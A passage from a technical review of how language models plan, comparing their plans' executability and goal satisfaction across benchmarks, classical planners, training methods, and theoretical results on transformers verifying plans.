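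In Armony and colleagues' Satellite tests, eight models wrote out the state before and after each action. Of the resulting plans, 79% ran but missed the goal, and at most 4% contained an impossible action. After similar training, the fine-tuned Qwen model from the previous section missed the goal with every plan it wrote for unfamiliar domains.

### Frontier models against classical planners

Corrêa and colleagues tested much stronger models on much harder tasks. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Their Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench. They also ran three classical planners for comparison, giving each 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

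| System | Solved, original names | Solved, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 tasks, while the best planner solved 234. When the tasks were obfuscated, Gemini solved 231 and the planner again solved 234. A few years earlier, language models had struggled with problems with five blocks.

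Results differ widely between domains, which the overall scores don't show. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in Spanner and 44 in Childsnack, where the best planners solved 38 and 31. It solved 16 in Rovers, where LAMA solved 34, and 15 in Sokoban, where Scorpion Maidu solved 22. The language models did particularly well in domains where plans repeat the same pattern of actions.

Small differences between the totals mean little. In the Transport domain, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 30 tasks with the original names and 34 with random strings in their place. Removing the meaning of the names should not help, so changes of this size are probably due to chance.

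The model recognised four of the obfuscated domains from their structure, including Blocksworld and Sokoban. Its total fell by seven tasks across those four and by seven across the four it didn't recognise, so there is little sign that memory of similar tasks helped it in the domains it recognised.

These scores don't show which of the two tests a plan failed, and some failures may have been answers with no usable plan. On obfuscated tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning sometimes reached the limit of 65,536 tokens.

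The valid plans are some evidence about executability, because every action in them had to be possible. Several are more than 200 steps long, and GPT-5 wrote one with 1,729 steps. If each action had an independent 1% chance of being impossible, only about 13% of 200-step plans would run. The models must therefore choose impossible actions very rarely on at least some kinds of task.

Missed goals are not necessarily the main problem now. Armony and colleagues found that nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's plans for three-block Blocksworld tasks ran, but most missed the goal. Yet the same model solved 34 of the 45 Blocksworld tasks in the benchmark of Corrêa and colleagues, which are generally far larger. Difficulty can't explain this difference, so the prompts, the model settings or the way of reading the answers must have had a large effect.

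### Adding one sentence to the task

Results on familiar domains may also overstate how well models plan. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) added a one-sentence constraint to tasks in Blocksworld and in a domain about finding a coin in a house. One constraint is that whoever moves the red block must move the yellow block immediately afterwards. They tested several reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 3 Flash. The constraints often halved the share of correct plans, and even Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model, lost around 30%.

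They list broken preconditions, ignored constraints and plans for impossible tasks among the errors, but not how common each was. A constraint on the order of actions is also hard to assign to either test. The original definitions don't cover such constraints, so which test a plan fails when it breaks one depends on how the constraint is encoded. A modeller could encode the rule about the red and yellow blocks by making every other action impossible until the yellow block has moved, and by adding to the goal that no such move is still due. A plan that moves the green block after the red one would then fail on executability, while a plan that ends right after moving the red block would be executable but miss the goal.

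### Tasks with numbers

There is much less evidence about numeric tasks. Corrêa and colleagues leave numeric planning, which they call an open challenge, out of their benchmark. The LoadBalancing domain is the most direct test of numeric planning in the studies discussed here.

Each server in LoadBalancing has a load, which is the number of "buckets" of traffic assigned to it, and a fixed capacity. Assigning a bucket requires spare capacity and adds one to the load. Switching off a server requires a load of zero. In the first task, servers 1 and 2 each handle one bucket and can handle three, and a third bucket is waiting. The goal is to have all three buckets on server 1 and server 2 switched off. A valid plan changes the loads like this:

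| Action | Load of server 1 | Load of server 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 |
| Remove bucket 2 from server 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Assign bucket 2 to server 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Assign bucket 3 to server 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Switch off server 2 | 3 | 0 |

GPT-4o found this plan with direct prompting. A plan that began by switching off server 2 would fail at its first step, because the server's load would still be one.

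LoadBalancing was the easiest of the five domains for whole plans, with an E of 67.2% and a V of 55.7%. About a quarter of the failed plans ran but missed the goal, compared with 6% in the other four domains together. The example suggests that the domain's use of numbers isn't the reason. Its goal doesn't mention a number, and errors in tracking the loads would be more likely to make a plan overfill a server or switch one off too early, and both violate preconditions.

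It also tests only simple arithmetic. The loads are small whole numbers that change by one, and the shortest valid plans have only three to eight actions. A modeller could replace the loads with named levels, as Fox and Long did for fuel. In the van's task, by contrast, each road uses a different amount of fuel, and the goal sets a minimum for the fuel left.

Kang reports separate figures for the two tests, but no precondition or goal in the tasks depends on a number. The tasks are workflows, generated by Kang's program NL2Flow, in which a system calls services and asks the user for missing information. An action is possible once all its inputs are known, and the goal is to have carried out one or two particular actions. The PDDL files contain numeric variables, but these only track the plan's total cost. An illustrative workflow for booking a business trip does check that the flight and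 hotel together cost less than 1,500, but the generated tasks have no such step.

On the solvable tasks, Llama 3.1 405B had an E of 91% and a V of 85%, so impossible actions were again somewhat more common than missed goals (9% versus 6%). The tasks were easy, with optimal plans of at most eight steps. These figures may not be directly comparable with the others because Kang checked the plans differently. VAL couldn't process NL2Flow's PDDL, so Kang used a planner to check whether the model's actions could be carried out and were compatible with the goal, instead of replaying each plan.

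The numeric evidence therefore consists of eight solvable LoadBalancing tasks and four older models. Neither study measures how often a model meets a numeric goal such as the van's two litres of fuel.

### Recognising that no plan exists

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues made their unsolvable tasks by slightly changing solvable ones. In Logistics, they removed the only truck in the destination city. In LoadBalancing, they lowered a server's capacity below what it needed. In Blocksworld, they asked for a circular tower, in which every block is on another block.

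The models recognised unsolvable tasks in 32 of 360 attempts, or 8.9%. The best combinations of model and method recognised four of the ten tasks. For whole plans, 13 of the 22 correct answers came from one Gripper task in which neither of the robot's grippers could ever pick up a ball. On the other nine tasks, the models were right in about 4% of attempts. They never recognised an unsolvable Blocksworld task when writing whole plans, and did so once in 48 attempts in LoadBalancing.

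The models made the opposite mistake, calling a solvable task unsolvable, only once in 1,440 attempts. They nearly always produced some plan, so this low rate doesn't show that they could tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones.

Better planning doesn't necessarily help a model recognise unsolvable tasks. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite an earlier result in which o1-preview recognised only 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld tasks. Kang also found that all the models tested had difficulty with unsolvable workflows. Llama 3.3 70B had the best overall score largely because it recognised more of these, although Llama 3.1 405B was better on the solvable ones.

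In the robot experiments, however, the models often gave up on solvable tasks. Mendez-Mendez found that this was the main cause of failure for most versions of the system that used GPT-5 mini without extended reasoning. Those models worked in a loop and received reports of their earlier failures, which may have made them more likely to answer that no plan exists. Some also had to find positions for objects, and failures from giving up on a position were included in the count. A test of whether models can recognise unsolvable tasks must also include solvable ones, because a model that always gives up would be right about every unsolvable task.

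### The results side by side

A dash in this table means there is no comparable percentage. The rows differ in tasks, prompts and scoring, so they can't be used to rank the models.

| Study | Model and test | E | V | Dominant failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kambhampati and colleagues | GPT-4, several domains | – | about 12% | not separated |
| Bohnet and colleagues | Gemini 1.0 S, trained on small Blocksworld tasks, tested on larger ones | – | 34% | both kinds occurred |
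| Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues | four models, six prompting strategies | 43.5% | 38.0% | impossible action |
| Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues | GPT-4o, chain of thought | 80.0% | 77.5% | impossible action |
| Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, direct prompt | 45.0% | 25.0% | impossible action |
| Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues | GPT-4o as a ReAct agent | 52.5% | 40.0% | impossible action |
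| Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues | four models, LoadBalancing only | 67.2% | 55.7% | impossible action |
| Kang | Llama 3.1 405B, solvable workflows | 91% | 85% | impossible action, narrowly |
| Debnath and colleagues | Qwen 2.5-72B, renamed Blocksworld | – | 40% | malformed or impossible action |
| Mendez-Mendez | three models, Packing | – | – | impossible action |
| Mendez-Mendez | three models, Rovers | – | – | missed goal |
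| Armony and colleagues | eight models, Satellite, states written out | 96% | 17% | missed goal |
| Armony and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro, three-block Blocksworld | 95% | 34% | missed goal |
| Corrêa and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro, eight competition domains | – | 68% | not separated |
| Corrêa and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same domains obfuscated | – | 64% | not separated |

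## Why choosing the next action does not secure the goal

A language model writes a plan from the first action to the last, but the goal is about the state after the last action. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why plans written in this order fail, and these differ on which of the two tests the plans fail. A good explanation should account for that as well.

### Local coherence

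The van has ten litres of fuel and must deliver a parcel to B with at least two litres left. Once it has loaded the parcel, it can drive straight to B or go to A first. The current state and the length of one road are enough to check whether a drive is possible, but showing that driving to A is a mistake also requires adding the fuel for the road from A to B. At A, the van can no longer meet the goal, but it can still drive to B and unload, so a model that checks only whether the next action is possible would not detect the mistake.

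Huang and colleagues argue that left-to-right generation favours step-by-step consistency over reaching the goal. If that were the main reason for failure, most failed plans should run but end in the wrong state. Most of their own model's failed plans instead contained an impossible action. On the long tests, 57.7% of all its plans did, while 7.5% ran but missed the goal.

The training experiments fit the argument better. On the unseen domains, the methods that made more plans executable also lowered the goal-satisfiability rate. The same pattern appears more weakly in the long tests, where it doesn't depend on the lenient trace. In the table, "marked mistakes" means that the training plans included occasional wrong actions, each followed by a marker telling the model to try again.

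| Training texts | E | V | V/E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 42.3% | 34.8% | 82% |
| Permutation | 48.3% | 35.0% | 72% |
| Permutation, State CoT | 43.0% | 29.5% | 69% |
| Permutation, marked mistakes | 50.6% | 32.6% | 64% |
| Permutation, State CoT, marked mistakes | 49.4% | 27.5% | 56% |

With every method, a smaller share of the executable plans (V/E) reached the goal than with the plain model. The additional executable plans may have come from harder tasks, which would lower V/E but not V. In the last row, however, V is seven points lower than for the plain model, while E is seven points higher. Some of this training therefore seems to have made plans more likely to be executable but less likely to reach the goal, even though missed goals were never the more common failure.

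A failure to look ahead can also lead to an impossible action. In the first delivery example, the detour through the shop left too little fuel for the drive home. After such a mistake, a model misses the goal if it writes only possible actions, and violates a precondition if it writes the actions the goal requires. So a high rate of impossible actions is not evidence that a model looks ahead well.

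### Subgoals that get in each other's way

The *Sussman anomaly*, a Blocksworld task that planning researchers have discussed since the 1970s, shows how this happens. Block C is on A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. Achieving one half of the goal and then the other, the obvious approach, fails in both orders. If A goes onto B first, B is no longer free to move onto C. If B goes onto C first, A is at the bottom of a stack of three, and B has to come off again before A can move.

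The shortest valid plan begins with neither half. It clears A, then builds the stack from the bottom:

| Step | Valid plan | Plan that puts A on B first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack C from A | unstack C from A |
| 2 | put down C | put down C |
| 3 | pick up B | pick up A |
| 4 | stack B on C | stack A on B |
| 5 | pick up A | pick up B (impossible, because A is on it) |
| 6 | stack A on B | stack B on C |

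The two plans contain the same six actions. The plan on the right fails the executability test at step 5, but the mistake was made at step 3. The plan is still goal-satisfiable, because if the hand could pick up B with A on top, B would end up on C with A still on B.

The same mistake can have other results. If the model stops after step 4, the plan runs but meets only half of the goal. If it takes A back off B and starts over, the plan is valid but has ten actions. So interfering subgoals make a task harder, but they don't determine which test a bad plan fails.

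On the long tests, about 30% of the plain model's plans were goal-satisfiable but not executable. Actions in the wrong order would produce this result, but so would other errors, such as leaving out an action that frees a block. In Blocksworld, a model can avoid the interference without any search by putting every block on the table and then building upwards, a trick Corrêa and colleagues saw in Gemini's reasoning. Here that gives exactly the valid plan shown in the table.

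### Compounding error

If each action has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that 100 actions in a row are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%. Huang and colleagues cite this calculation as a reason why language models can't guarantee sound long plans. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn it around. If p is the chance of getting one step right, the number of steps at which the chance of complete success falls to s is

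H = ln s / ln p

At even odds of success (s = 0.5), a plan can have 69 steps if the accuracy per step, p, is 0.99, and 693 steps if p is 0.999. A 200-step plan needs a p of about 0.9965 for the same odds. When p is close to 1, a small increase allows much longer plans.

The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success, regardless of the task or the earlier steps. But error rates differ between tasks. Suppose a model never makes a mistake on half of its tasks and has a 2% chance of error per step on the other half. Its average error rate is still 1%, but it gets through 100 steps on about 57% of tasks, rather than the 37% the formula gives.

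Accuracy can also fall as a task goes on. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. They then gave the models one word per turn and asked for the running total, which requires no planning. The best model in that experiment, Qwen3-32B, almost always got the first total right, but the chance that it had made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when all the earlier answers were correct, and it fell further as the share of errors rose.

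Of the two effects, the decline after correct answers matters more for plan validity. A single impossible action makes a plan invalid, whether or not it leads to others.

A constant error rate per action explains very little of the drop that Huang and colleagues found. On familiar tasks, with plans of 3 to 16 actions, 99.8% of the plain model's plans ran. Compounding would have the largest effect if all of those plans had 3 actions and all the long ones had 32. Even then, about 98% of the long plans should have run, but only 42% did. The error rate per action must have risen steeply on the long tasks, which also tend to involve more objects.

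Compounding errors explain impossible actions better than they explain missed goals. A single impossible action makes the whole plan unexecutable, so the chances of each action being possible multiply. A poor but possible action can often be reversed. For example, the hand can put a block back, and a van with enough fuel can turn round. A plan can also miss its goal through a single mistake at the end, such as leaving out the return trip, which is in principle no more likely after fifty actions than after three.

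### Plans of unfamiliar length

A model trained only on short plans may have learned when plans usually stop. Huang and colleagues suspected something similar in Childsnack, where their model often left several children unserved, although nearly all the failed plans there also contained an impossible action.

To test the effect of length, the researchers gave the model the first 15 actions of a correct plan for each long task and had it write the rest, which was about as long as the plans in training. For the version with both kinds of chain of thought, the share of valid plans rose from 23.8% to 54.2%, the largest gain of any method they compared. They conclude that the written reasoning works for plans of familiar length but fails on longer ones.

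The improvement could simply reflect having fewer actions left to get wrong, since compounding error would produce almost the same gain. If a typical long plan has 25 actions, 10 remain after the hint. A model with a constant error rate per action that gets all 25 right 23.8% of the time would get all 10 right 0.238^(10/25) of the time, or 56%.

Ordinary short tasks may be the more informative comparison. The same version of the model produced valid plans for 98.7% of them, and the hint should have brought it close to that figure if unfamiliar length were the whole problem. A short task states its initial state in the prompt, but after 15 supplied actions the model has to work out the current state itself, often with more objects to track.

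### Training with the answer in view

The compounding-error argument starts from a model that nearly always predicts the right next step. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) examines how training might fail to produce such a model. Bachmann and Nagarajan grant that generating text from left to right is no obstacle in principle. Any probability distribution over texts can be written as a product of next-token probabilities, so a perfect next-token predictor for valid plans would write only valid plans. They attribute the difficulty to *teacher forcing*, the standard training method, in which the model is always given the correct beginning of an answer and predicts the next token.

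The test is a path-finding task in which several separate paths lead outwards from a central node. The prompt lists all the connections in random order and names the centre and the node at the end of one path. The model has to write the path between them. In planning terms, each step along a connection is an action, and only the first step involves a choice. Working backwards from the end node involves no choice, because exactly one connection leads from each node back towards the centre.

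In training, however, the model's input includes the correct nodes so far. It can find every node after the first by following the one outward connection from the previous node, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once a model has learned the shortcut, only the first node of each example can still train it to look ahead.

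They trained three models on 200,000 examples for each graph shape and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. These are the results for paths of five nodes:

| Number of paths | Accuracy, written from the centre | Accuracy, written from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48.5–49.8% | 98.5–99.9% |
| 5 | 19.1–20.2% | 99.1–100% |
| 10 | 8.1–10.3% | 99.5–99.8% |

When the models wrote the path starting from the centre, they reached the goal about as often as they would have by picking a path at random. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a randomly chosen first node, the models followed that path to its end at least 95% of the time on these graphs, wherever it led. Almost every plan was therefore executable, but it reached the goal only by luck. This is what one would expect from the local-coherence argument. Compounding error played almost no part in the failures, since a model given the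 correct first node still did well on paths of 40 nodes.

Later work has narrowed the conclusion. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) reproduced the failure in all 11 runs for each number of paths from two to five. The models succeeded in every run when the prompt began with the question and kept each path's connections together. But that version is much easier, because a model can find the first node by counting back a fixed number of positions from the goal.

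In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) then got next-token training to work with shuffled connections. Varying the path lengths was enough, for example, and so was sometimes naming a node in the middle of a path as the target. The shortcut is still available in these versions, but the training examples now include easier forms of the same problem. None of the changes worked well on larger graphs. In another experiment, the models had to match the first node of each path with its last, and they often failed even though following a path involves no choices. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is piecing together a path from a shuffled list, and that this is not really planning.

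*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) reports a counterexample. The models memorised the connections of one fixed graph instead of reading a new graph in each prompt. With next-token training, they learned to write paths to end nodes whose complete paths they had never seen, even on very large graphs. A planning task usually brings new objects and a new initial state, so it is closer to the original version, which puts the graph in the prompt.

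Other researchers changed the training objective or the order in which models write tokens. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict several tokens ahead, but the models still wrote one token at a time when tested. On a graph with two paths, training to predict two tokens ahead gave 100% accuracy with 500,000 examples, while next-token training stayed at 50%. They also tested models on trees that branch at every node, where the shortcut doesn't work. Next-token training improved with more data on these trees but usually remained behind multi-token training, so the shortcut can't be the only reason for the difference.

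*Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (Trainin, Abend and colleagues, 2026) compared left-to-right models with diffusion models, which can fill in the tokens of an answer in any order. Both learned the path-finding task, but the left-to-right models needed many more examples as the graphs grew. The diffusion models had learned to fill in the path from the goal backwards. When both kinds of model had to write the path in reverse, they needed similar amounts of data.

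The path-finding results show that models can be slow to learn to look ahead through next-token training, and that in an extreme case they can fail to learn it at all. The results don't show how often this happens with ordinary plans. Huang and colleagues' model was also given the correct beginning of every plan during training, and it still produced valid plans for 99.3% of familiar tasks.

### The complexity of finding a plan

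Checking a plan takes time roughly proportional to its length, but finding one can be much harder. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete for tasks without numeric variables. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, and no known algorithm solves them in polynomial time. Part of the difficulty is that a short description can require an enormous plan. A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs fits easily into a prompt but needs 1,048,575 moves. Malte Helmert showed in 2002 that plan existence is undecidable in general for tasks with numeric variables.

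These results apply to every planner, but they concern the hardest tasks of unlimited size, so they don't limit the score on a fixed benchmark. A table of 360 stored plans would solve a 360-task benchmark, however hard the plans were to compute. Numeric planning is undecidable in general, but that doesn't make any particular numeric task hard. For example, the van's fuel can only go down, so a program can try every possible state.

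A domain can also be easier than its reputation suggests. Finding the shortest plan in Blocksworld is NP-hard, and Huang and colleagues mention NP-hardness when they discuss their model's collapse on long plans, but their test accepted any valid plan. Putting every block on the table and then rebuilding produces a valid plan without search, using at most four actions per block. For the largest task in the benchmark of Corrêa and colleagues, which has 477 blocks, that is at most 1,908 actions.

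Computational complexity makes the local-coherence argument more precise. A simple program can usually produce an executable plan of any length by choosing, at each step, an action whose preconditions hold. No rule that takes similarly little computation leads to the goal in every domain. Language models don't reliably apply even the simple rule of checking preconditions, which is why so many of their plans contain impossible actions.

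A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, also does a limited amount of computation for each token. If the model writes only the plan, it has to do all the looking ahead needed to choose the first action before writing it. If the task is hard enough, the model can't do sufficient computation in that time.

### What working-out adds

Reasoning models are the strongest evidence against the idea that generating text from left to right prevents planning, because they also generate text in this order and some of their valid plans have more than 200 steps. The longest, by GPT-5, has 1,729 steps. A model would need an error rate of about one in 2,500 per step to have a 50% chance of completing a plan of that length.

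The working-out comes before the plan and isn't part of it, so the model can consider actions in a different order from the plan's. On the path-finding task, it can write the path backwards from the goal, one easy lookup at a time, and then copy the nodes in reverse. The first node of the answer, which was so hard to predict, is already in the text when the model starts copying. In the Sussman anomaly, a model can try putting A on B, notice that B can't be moved while A is on it, and drop the idea, whereas the same action written directly into the plan would have stayed there.

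Written reasoning also lets a model spend more computation on harder tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote considerably more reasoning on the obfuscated tasks of Corrêa and colleagues than on the originals. When Sinha and colleagues asked for many additions in a single turn of the running-total task, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage four without written reasoning, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, managed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Reasoning models were also no more likely to make mistakes after seeing errors in their earlier answers.

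A model given space to work before answering still has to learn what to write there. Frydenlund trained models to list the path's nodes in any order before answering. The models didn't discover that listing them backward would make the task easy, although they learned the backward order readily when the training texts used it. In *Looking beyond the next token* (2025), the training texts instead included a later stretch of the path as a subgoal before the full answer. A model trained this way could write its own subgoal and find the correct path on graphs with two paths of ten nodes.

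A long plan doesn't always require looking far ahead. GPT-5's 1,729-step plan is for Miconic, a domain in which a lift takes passengers to their floors. The lift can serve one passenger after another, and no trip makes a later one impossible. Such a plan is good evidence that a model can produce many steps without an error, but weaker evidence that it can avoid dead ends. Sokoban tests this better, because a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only a third of the Sokoban tasks, while the best planner solved about half.

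## Whether a transformer can work out where its plan ends

To look ahead, a model has to compute the state its actions lead to. After "load the parcel, drive to A, drive to B", the van is at B with one litre of fuel, but this state isn't written in the plan. A validator computes it by updating the state after every action. A transformer that doesn't write out intermediate steps has to infer it from the list of actions, with a limited amount of computation per token. Whether it can depends partly on how the domain's actions change the state.

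Plan verification, or deciding whether a given plan is valid, is a convenient way to study this because it requires a model to track the state but not to choose actions.

### Counting actions instead of replaying them

Sarrof and colleagues ask whether a transformer that has learned to verify short plans can also verify longer ones. They mainly use C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting. At each position in a text, a C-RASP program can test which token is there, look back a fixed number of tokens, count earlier positions that meet a condition, and add, subtract or compare counts. Earlier research proved, under idealised assumptions about training, that if a C-RASP program solves a task, transformers trained on short inputs will also solve it on longer ones. In experiments, transformers have tended to fail on longer inputs when no such program exists.

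Suppose a plan adds red balls to a bag or removes them, and the only relevant fact is whether the bag contains any. The bag starts with none. If the rules allow "add" only when red is absent and "remove" only when it is present, the two actions must alternate. The number of additions minus the number of removals is then one when the bag contains red and zero when it doesn't. If an action breaks the rules, the difference still matches the bag's contents up to that point, so the program can detect the failed precondition and reject the plan.

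Now suppose both actions are always possible, and adding red to a bag that already has it changes nothing. The plans "add, remove, add" and "add, add, remove" both contain two additions and one removal, but only "add, remove, add" leaves red in the bag. Counting can't distinguish them, so the program would have to find the last action that affected red. That action could be any distance back, and C-RASP has no general way to find it.

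When actions have conditional effects, even knowing the last action may not be enough to determine the final state. If pressing a switch turns a lamp on when it is off and off when it is on, the final state depends on whether the number of presses is odd or even. This is the parity problem, which C-RASP can't solve either.

Sarrof and colleagues distinguish four classes of domain along these lines. STRIPS is the basic planning formalism, with true-or-false facts and no conditional effects.

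| Class | Restriction | What settles whether a fact holds |
|---|---|---|
| Delete-free | actions never make a fact false | whether it held at the start or any action added it |
| Well-formed | every effect changes a fact whenever the action happens | its initial value, plus additions, minus deletions |
| STRIPS | no conditional effects | the last action that added or deleted it |
| Conditional effects | none | in some domains, whether a count is odd or even |

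The definition of "well-formed" is less strict than it sounds because it considers only reachable states. For example, the van's loading action doesn't explicitly require that the parcel be outside the van. But in any reachable state, a parcel at the depot is not in the van, so loading always changes both facts. Sarrof and colleagues checked the ten domains of a 2023 planning competition by hand and found that seven were well-formed.

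The Satellite domain was not well-formed, because a satellite can take the same photograph twice. But no action deletes a photograph, so it is enough to track whether the satellite has ever taken it. A domain that is not well-formed can therefore still be easy to verify.

### The theorems

Sarrof and colleagues prove that, for a fixed set of objects, a C-RASP program can verify plans of any length in every delete-free or well-formed domain. They also prove that some STRIPS domains, and some domains with conditional effects, have no such program.

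Their STRIPS example has a single fact, "on", and three actions that are always possible: switch on, switch off and wait. The goal is "on". A plan is valid if and only if its last action other than waiting is "switch on". Every plan in this domain is executable, so only the goal test is difficult. Checking executability would be difficult for the same reason if another action had "on" as a precondition.

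C-RASP needs a fixed vocabulary, but longer plans often involve more objects. Sarrof and colleagues therefore introduce C\*-RASP, which can also compare object names at fixed distances from two positions. For example, a program can check that a ball was in the right room at the start by comparing the names in the "pick" action with those in the initial state, without a separate rule for each ball. The same division between the classes holds here, so for delete-free and well-formed domains the guarantee covers plans with more objects as well as more actions.

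The guarantee applies to an idealised learner that selects the simplest transformer giving the right answer on every input up to half the target length. Real training uses a sample of inputs and may produce a different solution. The theorems cover only verification without chain of thought.

### Testing the theory

Sarrof and colleagues trained small transformers with the GPT-2 architecture on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of up to 200. Each input contained the initial state, the plan and the goal, and the model had to add "correct" or "incorrect". Half the plans were valid. The others either missed the goal or contained an impossible action. In domains where every action is always possible, all the invalid plans missed the goal.

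The clearest comparison uses two versions of the bag domain, with several bags and colours. Both models were almost perfect on plans of familiar length. The researchers then varied the number of objects and the length of the plan separately:

| Test plans | Well-formed version | STRIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| 100 actions, 13 objects | 99.98% | 80.2% |
| 100 actions, 15 objects | 99.5% | 66.6% |
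| 141–160 actions, 15 objects | 99.9% | 67.1% |
| 181–200 actions, 15 objects | 99.3% | 63.5% |

Guessing would score 50%. The STRIPS model had apparently learned a method that worked only on plans like those in its training data. In a version of Gripper with heavy balls, the well-formed and delete-free models both did well, although the delete-free model's accuracy fell to 90.1% on the longest plans.

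The third domain, Lights Out, is a five-by-five grid of lamps in which pressing a lamp switches it and its neighbours, and the goal is to turn them all off. In the version with conditional effects, where a press turns each affected lamp on or off depending on its current state, the model's accuracy stayed at chance even on plans of lengths seen in training. The well-formed version has 512 separate actions, each specifying which of the affected lamps are on beforehand, and the model was almost perfect on it at every length.

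This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks. The last press in a valid plan must come when the pressed lamp and all its neighbours are on, because otherwise some lamp would still be on afterwards. Sarrof and colleagues made plans that miss the goal by replacing the last action with a different possible one, and on this grid no other possible press meets that condition. If these were the only invalid plans, the name of the last action would show whether a plan is valid, and a model could score 100% without counting anything. In the conditional version, the name of the last action doesn't reveal this.

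### What a transformer can express and what it learns

A transformer can in principle look up the last action that changed a given fact. Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, design a transformer with a separate attention head for each fact. When an action needs that fact, the head finds the most recent earlier action that changed it and checks whether that action made it false. They prove that, with the right weights, the transformer correctly classifies every sequence of actions in any STRIPS domain with a fixed set of facts.

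The theorem is consistent with the theorems of Sarrof and colleagues. It shows that suitable weights exist for a network with a special kind of attention, whereas theirs concern what an ordinary transformer will learn from short examples.

Núñez-Molina and colleagues turn the goal test into an executability test. They add "test" actions to the end of each sequence, each with one fact as its precondition and no effects. A plan reaches its goal if and only if the test actions for all the goal facts can be executed.

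They also trained a more ordinary transformer with *stick-breaking attention*, which favours recent actions. If S(i, j) is a score between 0 and 1 for how relevant action j is to action i, the attention weight is

S′(i, j) = S(i, j) · (1 − S(i, j+1)) · … · (1 − S(i, i−1))

So a relevant action takes attention away from everything before it. If all the scores are 0 or 1, only the most recent relevant action gets any weight.

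In four of the five domains, the training sequences had up to 50 domain actions and the test sequences up to 200. In the fifth, Maze, the limits were 200 and 400. Transformers with the usual softmax attention classified at least 99% of the training sequences correctly but only 24–58% of the test sequences. With stick-breaking attention, the test scores were 96–100%. A sequence counted as correct only if the model was right about every action in it, so even a low error rate per action could produce a low score on long sequences.

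One of these domains was Ferry, which Sarrof and colleagues classify as well-formed. Softmax transformers should therefore be able to verify long Ferry plans by counting, but the two that Núñez-Molina and colleagues trained scored 26% and 53%. The comparison is rough, because the test sequences were up to four times the training length and the scoring was strict. Still, the result suggests that transformers don't always learn the counting method when one exists.

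The softmax transformers had nevertheless learned the rules. Núñez-Molina and colleagues used each network's outputs on the test actions to determine which facts held at every point in the short sequences, then worked out the preconditions and effects from those facts. A classical planner using these rules solved 98–100% of new tasks. The networks could apply the rules over short sequences but failed to keep track of the facts over long ones.

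### Tracking numbers

Neither set of theorems covers numeric effects, because both use only true-or-false facts. The definitions do allow some inferences.

Fixed additions and subtractions should be easy to track by counting. In the van's task, let a, b and c be the number of drives from the depot to A, from A to B, and from the depot straight to B. The remaining fuel is 10 − 4a − 5b − 7c, so the goal of at least two litres becomes

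4a + 5b + 7c ≤ 8

The direct plan gives 7 and passes, while the detour gives 9 and fails. A C-RASP program can make this comparison because it can add the same count several times. If the road lengths differ from task to task, the program would have to multiply a count by a number in the prompt, and C-RASP has no operation for that.

Assignments are harder. If a van can fill its tank at a garage, its fuel depends on the last refuelling and the drives since then. A variable that actions can set to 0 or 1, with a goal of 1, reproduces the switch example exactly, so the negative results apply to some numeric domains too.

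### What fine-tuned planners encode

The experiments so far used small networks trained to judge sequences of actions. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) instead studied a language model that writes plans. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on Blocksworld and a simplified Logistics, then used *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a particular piece of information from the model's internal activity.

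From the middle layers onwards, the probes predicted almost perfectly whether a possible next action met its preconditions. They were less successful with the state itself. In Blocksworld, a probe could detect whether the hand was empty but often not which block was on which. This may partly be because, for any given pair of blocks, one is rarely on the other, so the probe has few positive examples to train on. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, and Emami and colleagues did not test whether the model uses it to choose actions.

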